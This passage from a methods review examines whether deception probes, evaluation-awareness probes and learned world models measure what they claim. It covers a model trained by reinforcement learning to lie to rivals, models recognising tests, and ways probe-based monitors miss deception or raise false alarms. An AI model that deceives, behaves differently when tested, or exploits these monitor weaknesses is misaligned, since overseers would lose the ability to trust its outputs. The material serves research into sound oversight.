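Suppose two rival trials with a bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a bit of 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The trial with a bit of 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC for the truth is 0.25. The other three pairs are in the right order for the prescribed answer, so its AUROC is 0.75.

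A truth probe that scores far below chance on lies may therefore be a good detector of the prescribed answer. The score alone doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the model's final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, with a standard deviation of 0.005 over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the truth. Reversing the first probe would raise its AUROC on rival trials to 0.994, but it would presumably then rank the ally trials in the wrong order.

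The second probe was trained on 700 examples and the first on roughly 350, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement. Jayabahu also didn't keep the second probe's AUROC on ally trials, so we don't know whether it works for both kinds of user. And a probe fitted on ally trials doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-fitted probes predicted the truth with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

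Jayabahu says the most important limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This suggests that a probe can also read an answer the model has computed, but no model lied reliably in that version.

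The main experiments also cover only one game with one-letter answers, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the low scores in other studies. A bit that a probe can read may not affect the model's answer. When Jayabahu added the successful probe's direction to the Gemma model's activations, at most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful. The remedy needs labeled examples of deception, which a team may not have for a model it has never caught lying.

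### Refitting the probe can create a difference

Researchers who compare several prompts or training checkpoints often fit a new probe for each one. A difference in scores may then come from a change in the model's representation or in the probe.

Jayabahu distinguished between these explanations by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 system prompts that told it to deceive rivals, each in different words, without changing the model's weights. With a new probe for each of 14 prompts, the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the representation of truth. A single probe, fitted on the fifteenth prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14.

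For one prompt, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so testing them on honest examples gave no reason to prefer either.

Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. Probes fitted on stated bits and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000. It's best to report both scores before concluding that a representation has changed.

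### Honest answers that look deceptive

A deception probe might also respond to falsehood, fiction or acting. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this with honest answers that resemble lies. They used two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) developed for Llama-3.3-70B. One was trained on factual statements made under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie.

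In every test the model did what the user openly asked for, so any answer that the probe called deceptive was a false positive.

| Honest test | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 87–100% |
| A game of "Wrong Answers Only" | 87–100% |
| An actor reciting a character's lie | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction probe |
| Speaking as an alien | Below 36% |
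| Paraphrasing someone's lie | Below 36% |
| Translating someone's lie into Spanish | Below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes detect role-play, false content or the topic of deception instead of an intention to deceive. False content can't be the whole explanation, because the recital, paraphrase and translation tests all reused lies from the same data set and gave very different results. Acting out the lie may matter more than repeating it. But the paraphrase and translation shown as examples also include honest remarks about the rewording. Because the method averages the probe's score over the whole answer, these remarks may have diluted the signal.

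The low rate for the alien is also less reassuring than it looks, because at least some of its answers weren't false. In the published example, it correctly names Russia as the largest country. Every rate in the table depends on the score threshold for calling an answer deceptive. Comparing the look-alikes with real lies by AUROC would remove that dependence.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked whether better training data would help. They had three language models answer factual questions as a normal assistant and as 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther. A probe could separate these answers by detecting the character's system prompt, so the team also placed the true and false answers under the same character prompt.

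Another of their tests reverses the usual link between honesty and following instructions. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, as more truthful than "[11]". The scores below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|
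| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false factual statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Factual statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the team's own probe. Its training data include questions with a system prompt that calls for the wrong answer, so the true answer breaks the instruction and is also the less likely one. The probe also scored 1.000 on two further tests, in which the true answer was unlikely or contradicted a character's private belief. On the two other language models, it scored at least 0.900 with both kinds of prompt.

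Its perfect score on the instruction test isn't surprising, since the training data targeted that problem. The score of 0.976 is better evidence because it comes from new questions and characters. Other confounders probably remain, though. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 under the same character prompt.

The new probe also doesn't fix the false alarms that Gupta and colleagues found. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as a normal assistant, even when the user asked for role-play. They reason that false content can do similar harm whatever its cause. The medieval peasant is lying by that definition, so a probe that works as they intended would flag him. A team that wants its probe to ignore harmless role-play would need to label such statements differently.

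### Recognizing a test or recognizing its format

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters for safety because a model might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers often look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. But benchmark questions tend to have a distinctive format, such as four options labeled A to D.

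Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed format with context to separate their effects. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova had another model rewrite user messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems to get ordinary requests in a test format. The study used opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of everyday dialogues, as tests in a casual format.

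Standard training used only benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. Paired training used all four kinds of prompt, labeled by context. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as an evaluation, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Context | Format | Standard training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
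| Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe followed the format almost perfectly. Prompt length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. A formal tone can't either, since rewriting user messages in academic language without the test format left the share near 0%.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the paired result as recovering a genuine context signal. The result does show that a linear probe can separate the contexts when format no longer reveals the answer. But the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognize the sources. This makes the 100% score on MuTual suspicious, because the first line of an everyday conversation contains little to suggest a test. A stronger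 check would leave one source out of training and test the probe on it.

Devbunova tested the paired probe on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks it wasn't trained on, and it classified all of them as ordinary use. The probe may have failed to generalize, or it may have been right that the model didn't recognize the prompts as tests, because they are harmful requests that a real user might send.

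Nayan and colleagues found separate evidence of a signal that survives rewording by training probes on questions from a situational-awareness benchmark and testing them on rewritten versions of held-out questions. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even though Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy at identifying evaluations fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But rewriting preserves a question's meaning, so the probes may have relied on subject matter. When the team asked models directly to classify Devbunova's prompts, the best of 32 runs had an AUROC of only 0.622, so format also distorts the models' own judgments.

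Another approach is to train on prompts that differ only in the stated audience. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts, one introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The resulting direction separated real chats from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models, and a control with random directions suggested that the separation wasn't a generic property of the activations. But the two test sets also differed in format and topic. The probe's score barely predicted whether a model would mention being tested (rank correlation below 0.19). However, that comparison had few positive cases, since at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness.

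All these studies label a prompt by its source or wording, which may not match what the model recognizes. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation. With a system prompt that reminded the model of its identity, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, 14.8% of answers to real users' messages, and only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, which is also a benchmark. Labeling every HarmBench prompt as a recognized evaluation would therefore be wrong for most of them.

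None of the ten linear probes tested reliably predicted the sign. The team built the probes on the original model but applied them to the retrained one, and retraining may have shifted the activations. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat good separation of two data sets as proof that a probe detects recognition in individual conversations.

### How well deception probes generalize

Deception probes can work well outside their training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their instruction probe on simple facts, yet it reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out strategic deception, including a case where a model concealed insider trading. A probe that only recognized the wording of its training prompts would be unlikely to score this well.

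However, the result depends heavily on those training prompts. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes, varying the honest and dishonest instructions, the facts, the layer and the part of the answer the probe reads. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. No other single factor accounted for more than 6%.

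With the original instructions, the Gemma probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten data sets and averaged 0.689. The probe also raised false alarms on fiction. In one example, the model plays a company spokesperson who is supposed to hide a safety problem, and the probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That would explain a score below chance in much the same way as perfect aliasing does.

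The best single set of instructions raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best of 16 types of deception for each data set raised it to 0.797. The second figure is optimistic because the team chose and scored the probes on the same data. But matching the probe to the type of deception still seems to help. The probe that scored best on one half of a data set also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

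*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports worse results when probes were moved between types of lie. Six kinds of probe had average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48 on four test sets, while probes trained within each test set averaged 0.93. One linear probe scored 0.84 when a model lied about itself in a game but 0.13 when a model denied having hazardous knowledge. A score of 0.13 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the probe was responding to a real difference between the answers, but it usually rated the honest ones as more deceptive than the lies. The 0.93 doesn't prove that those probes detected deception, because a probe trained within a data set can use any feature that happens to separate its lies from its honest answers.

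The strongest evidence in favor came in October, when *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) showed that probes trained on a large and varied set of falsehoods can outperform monitors that read only the text of an agent's actions. Many earlier failures probably came from narrow training data rather than a general limit on what probes can detect.

### How to build matched negatives

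A matched negative is an honest example that shares a suspicious feature with the deceptive ones. The following arithmetic shows why the proportions matter. Suppose a useless probe outputs 1 for role-play and 0 for everything else. If role-play makes up a share p of the deceptive examples and q of the honest ones, counting ties as half gives

AUROC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the probe scores 0.90 without detecting any deception. If role-play is equally common in both groups, it scores 0.5.

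1. Define deception and list the near misses that don't count. Decide in particular whether a falsehood in role-play is a lie, since the same probe can look excellent or useless depending on the answer.

2. List everything else that differs between the deceptive and honest training examples. The checklist by Gupta and colleagues includes role-play, high-stakes language, sentiment, format and length. The tests by von Klinski and colleagues add obedience to instructions and how likely the model was to give the answer.

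3. For each feature, collect deceptive and honest examples both with and without it, in equal proportions. Keep the rest of the text as similar as possible. A team can put a true and a false answer after the same prompt, or the same answer in two contexts. Hollinsworth and colleagues went further and used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, when only one of them has it. The visible text is then no help at all.

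4. Use some of these examples for training and keep entire sources or types for testing. A random split leaves every source on both sides, so the probe can pass by recognizing where an example came from.

5. Fix the probe and its threshold before running the test. Choose the threshold on ordinary honest conversations, which are what the monitor will mostly see.

6. Report the false-positive rate for each type of look-alike separately, because an average can hide a type that the probe flags every time. Report the share of matched lies it catches as well, since a probe that never flags anything has no false positives.

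## How large a difference counts

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.71 on the real labels and 0.66 on one set of shuffled labels. The gap could reflect information in the activations, luck, or a flaw in the test, and one shuffle isn't enough to tell which.

### Ranking the real score among shuffled ones

The permutation test for shuffled actions also works for labels. The team retrains and scores the probe on B shuffles, and if b of them score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is again

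p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

If the labels carry no information, the real labeling is one more random labeling. With B shuffles, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1 + B scores, so it ranks first with probability 1 / (1 + B). With 200 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/201, or about 0.005.

Many researchers leave out the 1s and report b/B. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this gives too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, a useless probe passes if its score ranks first or second out of 21, which happens 9.5% of the time. b/B can also be exactly zero, which stays significant after any correction for multiple tests. In their example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each gives about 30 zeros even if no gene has an effect. The same would happen with 30,000 autoencoder features.

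A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) tested probes on five representations with 200 shuffles, and all five had a p-value of 0.00498, the lowest possible with that many shuffles. These results are good evidence against chance, but they don't show which representation had the strongest effect. A p-value also depends on the amount of data. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) warns against comparing p-values between sets of layouts with different numbers of rooms. It instead compares the size of the variation and gives an interval.

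### Counting episodes instead of frames

Shuffling single frames overstates the evidence, by an amount that depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If an episode has m frames, and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n frames in total are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 50 episodes of 200 frames each, with ρ = 0.2. The 10,000 frames are worth about 10,000 / 40.8 = 245 independent frames, so a test that counts every frame has a standard error about 6.4 times too small.

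For an action shuffle, the team should therefore move complete action sequences between episodes, and resample complete episodes to get a confidence interval. For a probe, the equivalent unit is often a scenario that supplies several prompts. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, probed whether a language model's activations encode how a piece of evidence bears on a particular causal question. Their 144 training prompts came from 18 groups of related scenarios. In each of 1,000 permutations, they drew one relabeling per group and applied it to all the group's prompts. The test prompts came in pairs with the same evidence but different questions, so they kept each pair together when computing confidence intervals. In all three models, the probes scored higher than the permutations and got both prompts right in 18 to 21 of the 49 pairs.

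A permutation test with few independent units can't produce a very small p-value. With three deceptive scenarios and three honest ones, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so a one-sided p-value can't fall below 0.05 however many prompts each scenario contains. The test in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) had six possible relabelings, so its minimum p-value was 0.167. Adding scenarios can lower this minimum, but running more shuffles can't.

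### Repeating the selection inside the control

Suppose a team trains a probe at each of 32 layers, picks the best layer, and then shuffles the labels at that layer only. The real labels had 32 chances to score well, but each shuffle had only one. If a useless probe has a 5% chance of passing at any given layer, and the layers are independent, the chance that it passes at one or more of them is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

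In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) measure how much choosing the best result weakens the evidence. They use a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a convincing result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that at a layer chosen in advance, a valid probe passes 90% of the time and an invalid one 5% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. If researchers instead pick the best of 32 layers, an invalid probe passes about 81% of the time. The ratio is then at most 1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.2, so a pass is almost no evidence.

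Their remedy is to apply the whole analysis, including the selection rules, to the control. After each shuffle, the team trains probes at all 32 layers, repeats any tuning and records the best score. They then calculate the p-value by comparing the best real score with the best shuffled scores.

Neighboring layers often contain similar information, so testing 32 layers amounts to fewer than 32 independent attempts. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that the effective number of attempts often has no unique value. A team can avoid estimating this number by rerunning the whole analysis, but only for choices that code can repeat. If someone dropped an awkward data set by hand, the team needs new test data.

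The alternative is to make the choices beforehand, as Kong and Li did when they fixed the layer and the main tuning setting before evaluating the probes on the test set. They also ran an additional permutation test in which they did tune the probe, and they repeated the tuning in every permutation.

A harder test can also increase the likelihood ratio. Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate this with images reconstructed from brain activity. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, realism has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. If the right picture can be identified among 100 candidates from 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones, the ratio is 90.

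### Errors that more data won't remove

More data reduces random error but not systematic error, such as the bias that arises when healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated. Empirical calibration estimates the systematic error from many negative controls and includes it in the p-value.

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues introduced the method for drug safety in *Interpreting observational studies* (2014). They chose 37 drugs that they believed didn't cause acute liver injury and 67 that they believed didn't cause bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Only 34 of the liver controls and 46 of the bleeding controls had enough data for an estimate. An ordinary test should find a significant effect for about 5% of drugs that don't cause the outcome. It found one for 50% of the liver controls, and for 72% of the bleeding controls with each of two study designs.

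The method treats the bias in each control as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It estimates both from the controls, allowing for the random error in each. A new estimate y with standard error s then has

calibrated z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

The antidepressant sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2 for bleeding, with p below 0.001. But the harmless drugs had an average odds ratio of about 2.5 in the same design, and sertraline's calibrated p-value was 0.71. The tuberculosis drug isoniazid had an odds ratio of 4.0 for liver injury, which remained significant after calibration, with a p-value of 0.01.

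A similar calculation works for a world model. Suppose real actions reduce the prediction error by a share of 0.30 compared with shuffled ones, with a standard error of 0.05. The naive z is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, which looks overwhelming. The team then runs the same comparison on 40 placebo outcomes, such as earlier frames and objects out of reach. The real actions seem to help there too, by 0.15 on average, with a spread of 0.10 after allowing for random error. The calibrated z is

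(0.30 − 0.15) / √(0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.15 / 0.112 ≈ 1.34

and p is about 0.18. Even with unlimited data on the main outcome, z would rise only to 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5. To be significant at the current standard error, the effect would have to be at least 0.37.

The number of controls matters because σ is hard to estimate from only a few. If five controls have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval for σ runs from about 0.06 to 0.29. With 40 controls and the same standard deviation, it runs from about 0.08 to 0.13.

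The method assumes that the controls have no real effect, that their biases are roughly normally distributed, and that the bias in the main result comes from the same distribution. The controls can have different sources of bias, but each source must be plausible. Adding random numbers to a set of placebo outcomes would pull the estimated bias towards zero and make a world model's result look too good.

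Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen report in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) that calibration can be too cautious when its assumptions are slightly wrong and can allow too many false positives when they are badly wrong. It can also make real effects much harder to detect. They consider its routine use premature.

Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, reply that the simulated controls were unrealistically similar, and that their average odds ratio of 3 should have led any researcher to abandon the design. They recommend leaving out each control in turn and calibrating it with the others, after which about 5% of the controls should be significant. They accept that this check gives no certainty about the main result, whose bias may be different.

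They also accept that calibration hides real effects when the design is badly biased, but they blame the design. In a crude comparison of two painkillers, no odds ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could become significant after calibration, however large the sample. When they compared similar patients, there was little bias and calibration hardly changed the p-values. By the same reasoning, randomizing a robot's actions, where possible, is better than correcting for an operator's habits afterwards.

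Even a small bias can make spurious associations statistically significant in a large data set. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, 10 of 22 control outcomes were significant before calibration, although the typical bias was only about 6%. After calibration, none of the control outcomes or the eight skin diseases under study was significant.

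### Showing that a difference is absent

If a team counts any non-significant difference as a pass on a placebo test, the easiest way to pass is to test very few episodes. In a shuffle test, a small sample can instead make a model that uses its actions appear to ignore them.

An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the difference is small. Before the test, the team sets a margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It then computes a 90% confidence interval, which corresponds to testing each end of the margin at the 5% level. The table uses a margin of 5% in either direction.

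| 90% interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −4% to 12% | Inconclusive |
| −2% to 3% | Too small to matter |
| 1% to 4% | Probably real, but too small to matter |
| 7% to 15% | Large enough to matter |

A conventional test would find no significant difference in either of the first two cases, although only the second supports a pass.

The margin should depend on the size of the claimed effect. If real actions improve the main prediction by 30%, a bias that produces a 5% improvement on a placebo would explain only a small part of that effect. If real actions improve it by 6%, the same bias could explain most of the effect, so a 5% margin would be too large to be useful.

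The sample size determines the power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose a planner succeeds in 80% of episodes, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 70% when it shuffles the world model's actions. At the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290 episodes

With 50 episodes per condition, the test would detect this drop only about one time in five. If both true success rates are 80%, showing that they differ by less than 5 points takes even more episodes, about 1,100 per condition. Using the same starting states in both conditions usually reduces the number of episodes needed.

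A positive control can check the test's power. The Graph-JEPA's score of zero was informative because a keyword search scored almost the maximum on nearly the same test. But a control with a very large effect can't show that the test would detect a small one, so a more demanding control has an effect about as large as the smallest one that matters. For example, a team can take a model known to use its actions and average its predictions with those of a model that ignores them, giving the first model a small weight. If the shuffle test rarely detects this weakened response, a negative result for another model is only weak evidence that it ignores its actions.

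### Many tests and few training runs

A team that runs 40 tests at the 5% level should expect two to pass even if there are no real effects. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. A permutation test needs at least 799 shuffles to reach that threshold, so 200 are not enough.

Testing more episodes also can't show whether a result would hold if the team retrained the model with a different random seed. In the deformable-object study, the effect of shuffling the actions changed sign between training runs. For a claim about a training method, the sample size is therefore the number of training runs. With three runs, the 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side, compared with 0.7 for ten runs. If the claim is about one finished model, differences between seeds don't matter, and the team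 is better off testing more episodes.

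## Which controls to require before safety work relies on a model

A team can't run every control on every model. The controls it needs depend on how people will use the model's output and what happens if that output is wrong.

### A latent safety filter

Before the robot carries out an action, the world model predicts the latent z′ that would follow, and a learned function V rates it. If V(z′) isn't above a small threshold, a fallback policy takes over. V is the lowest safety margin the robot would reach even if it acted as safely as possible from then on:

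V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)}

Here ℓ(z) is the output of the failure classifier, which is negative for a failure. Suppose the values of ℓ(z) along the safest available path are 2, 1 and −1. V is the lowest of these, −1, so the filter blocks the action that leads there. If the world model wrongly predicts 2, 1 and 2, V is 1 and the filter allows the action. Engineers train V on sequences generated by the world model, called imagined rollouts, so these mistakes affect V's training as well as its use.

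*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training data didn't show what happens when the car enters one of them. When the world model predicted the result of driving into that region, its next frame showed the car in a safe place. A detector that checks only for unusual latents could miss this error, because the predicted safe state resembles the training data.

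If the world model ignores actions, the filter must either accept every action in a given state or refuse them all. The filter could still prevent many collisions by stopping the robot whenever it came near an obstacle. A drop in collisions is therefore not enough to show that a filter can tell dangerous actions from safe ones.

Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next latent and treated strong disagreement between them as a failure. They set the disagreement threshold on familiar data, which limits false alarms there but can't guarantee that unfamiliar dangers will exceed it. Cao and Bansal found a case where the method failed in *When World Models Lie* (2026). They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold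 until the car crashed.

The distance between the predicted latent and the latent of the next camera image was a better warning, because it rose sharply when the car entered the zone. Cao and Bansal built a filter that uses recent distances to estimate how far off the prediction might be, and looks for the lowest V within that range. They tested it on a robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using recorded motions and camera images delayed by ten steps, or about two thirds of a second. It prevented twice as many failures as the best of three rival filters. It took about 40 milliseconds per step instead of 17 or 18, which was still fast enough for the robot.

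This warning fails if the encoder has collapsed, because the predicted and observed latents are then always the same and the filter never becomes more cautious. It would also miss any hazard that the latent leaves out, such as the block in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues. Checks for collapse and overlap therefore have to come first.

Stricter filters can raise more false alarms. In another of Cao and Bansal's experiments, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they delayed the images or changed the model's time step, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures, but the robot often stalled before finishing. Cao and Bansal point out that an unfinished task is less harmful than an irreversible failure. That's true when a single vase is at stake, but operators may switch off a filter that keeps stopping the robot.

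Even random interruptions could prevent some failures, so a useful control triggers the fallback policy at random times, as often as the filter does. The difference in failures between the two shows how much the filter gains from intervening at the right moments.

### A simulator for testing robot policies

In a learned simulator, the policy chooses an action from the current frame, the world model generates the next frame, and this repeats until the episode ends. A person or another model then judges whether the robot succeeded. A team might use the results to choose a policy or to look for dangerous behavior.

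A vacuous simulator would show the robot succeeding whatever it did. This is a realistic worry because most robot training data show successful demonstrations. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by keeping the starting scene the same and altering successful actions so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. The tendency to show success anyway was widespread among the 12 model configurations, and larger models weren't reliably better at following actions.

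Testing the model on the unaltered actions is a necessary positive control. Without it, a model whose videos are too distorted to show a recognizable success would seem to predict failures well. More varied training data may help with the underlying problem. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a world model that learned from a robot playing on its own. Its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones, while the rival models captured only a narrow range of failures.

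Google DeepMind used its Veo simulator to search for unsafe behavior. The team edited hazards into pictures of a robot's workspace and kept only scenarios in which neither the picture nor the instruction alone was enough to determine what was safe. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team recreated these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

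This is good evidence that these failures weren't artifacts of the simulator, which sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. But the team recreated scenes in which the simulator had already shown a danger, so the results don't measure how many real dangers the simulator would miss. To estimate that, a team could start with unsafe behavior recorded on a real robot and check whether the simulator reproduces it.

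Missed dangers could be common, because a single rollout shows only one possible future. If an action causes a spill 5% of the time, ten independent rollouts of a perfect simulator have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of showing no spill. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steered video models towards a specified accident by adjusting their random noise while keeping it statistically ordinary. This raised the share of serious outcomes detected from 54% to 94%. A search like this needs its own negative control, because it might produce an accident from a safe action. The team tested it on a simulated car with known dynamics, where it produced failures only when they were possible.

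### Why a high correlation can mislead

The usual evidence for a simulator is a high correlation between simulated and real success rates. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six. These figures depend heavily on which policies the researchers chose.

*PrimeSim* (2026) compares two world models on eight policies whose success rates in a conventional simulator ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. One model's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with those rates. But it underestimated the three best policies, which had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85%. Its estimates for them were 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, so the best policy came last of the three. The correlation was high because it's easy to tell a very bad policy from a good one, but in practice a team often has to choose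 between its best few.

Correlation also ignores the size of the predicted change. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), one agent's true success rate fell from 15.3% to zero over five settings, while its predicted value fell only from 0.554 to 0.541. The correlation between the true and predicted values is still 0.87.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to put the robot in places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel. The simulator's results still had a correlation of 0.970 with the original real-world leaderboard. They take this to suggest that the simulator could be used to evaluate robots for such places, but they had no real results from those places for comparison. If changing the scene so drastically hardly affects the correlation, the ranking probably reflects the policies' general skill, so the correlation is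 weak evidence that the simulator gets any particular scene right.

The 0.983 has another possible explanation. The world model received the actions that each policy had chosen during the real trial, and these can reveal the outcome. For example, a robot that misses an object may reach for it again. A new policy has no recorded actions from a real trial.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, explain why an inaccurate simulator can still be useful. If it underestimates two policies by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly. But picking the highest score from a large group favors policies that the simulator happens to overestimate. On one of their two tasks, the normalized loss from choosing the policy the simulator scored highest rose from 0.047 to 0.083 as the group grew from 8 policies to 32. On the other task, the loss was tiny and shrank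 as the group grew.

They then trained ten policies per task further inside the fixed world model. The policies' real scores fell by 22 points on one task and 29 on the other, a large drop given that the original policies' scores ranged from 40 to 116 and from 24 to 171. The study is small, but it suggests that a simulator that ranks existing policies well may be unreliable once a team trains policies in it.

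### A probe that monitors a language model

People who rely on a deception monitor investigate the answers it flags and worry less about the rest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. In 100,000 answers, it will flag 90 deceptive and 999 honest ones, so about 8% of its alarms will be correct. That may be acceptable if people have time to review the roughly 1,100 flagged answers.

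A probe that only detects role-play might produce about as many alarms as a working deception probe, and a few would be correct by chance. Reviewers who expect mostly false alarms might not notice the problem. Missed deception is a bigger danger, because a model that deceives without role-play gets a low score, which the team may take as evidence of honesty.

The false alarms that Gupta and colleagues found show that this is a practical concern, so matched negatives are the most important control for a deception monitor. A text-only baseline is also useful, but a probe that takes much less compute to run than a second language model may only need to match its accuracy.

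### What researchers report and propose

Some robotics benchmarks already include useful controls. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test set with visually similar successes and failures, so a model can't predict the outcome from a scene's general look alone. Two of their measures of visual consistency also penalize videos in which almost nothing moves. They found that a model's ability to follow actions faithfully over long rollouts mattered more for evaluating policies than its short-term visual realism. The company behind the study builds world models, but has released the code and data.

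A world model that passes on one task may not be the right choice for another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares six world models on how often they predict each type of failure and the stage at which it happens. The most accurate model varied with the measure and with whether the robot was sweeping up trash or collecting clothes.

Controls that replace a policy's actions are less common in papers that present a new simulator. Google DeepMind doesn't report one for Veo, and Jeon and colleagues don't report one in their main text. Some comparisons with real robots are also very small. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares three policies, with five real trials of each per task. A random ranking of three policies has a one in six chance of being right.

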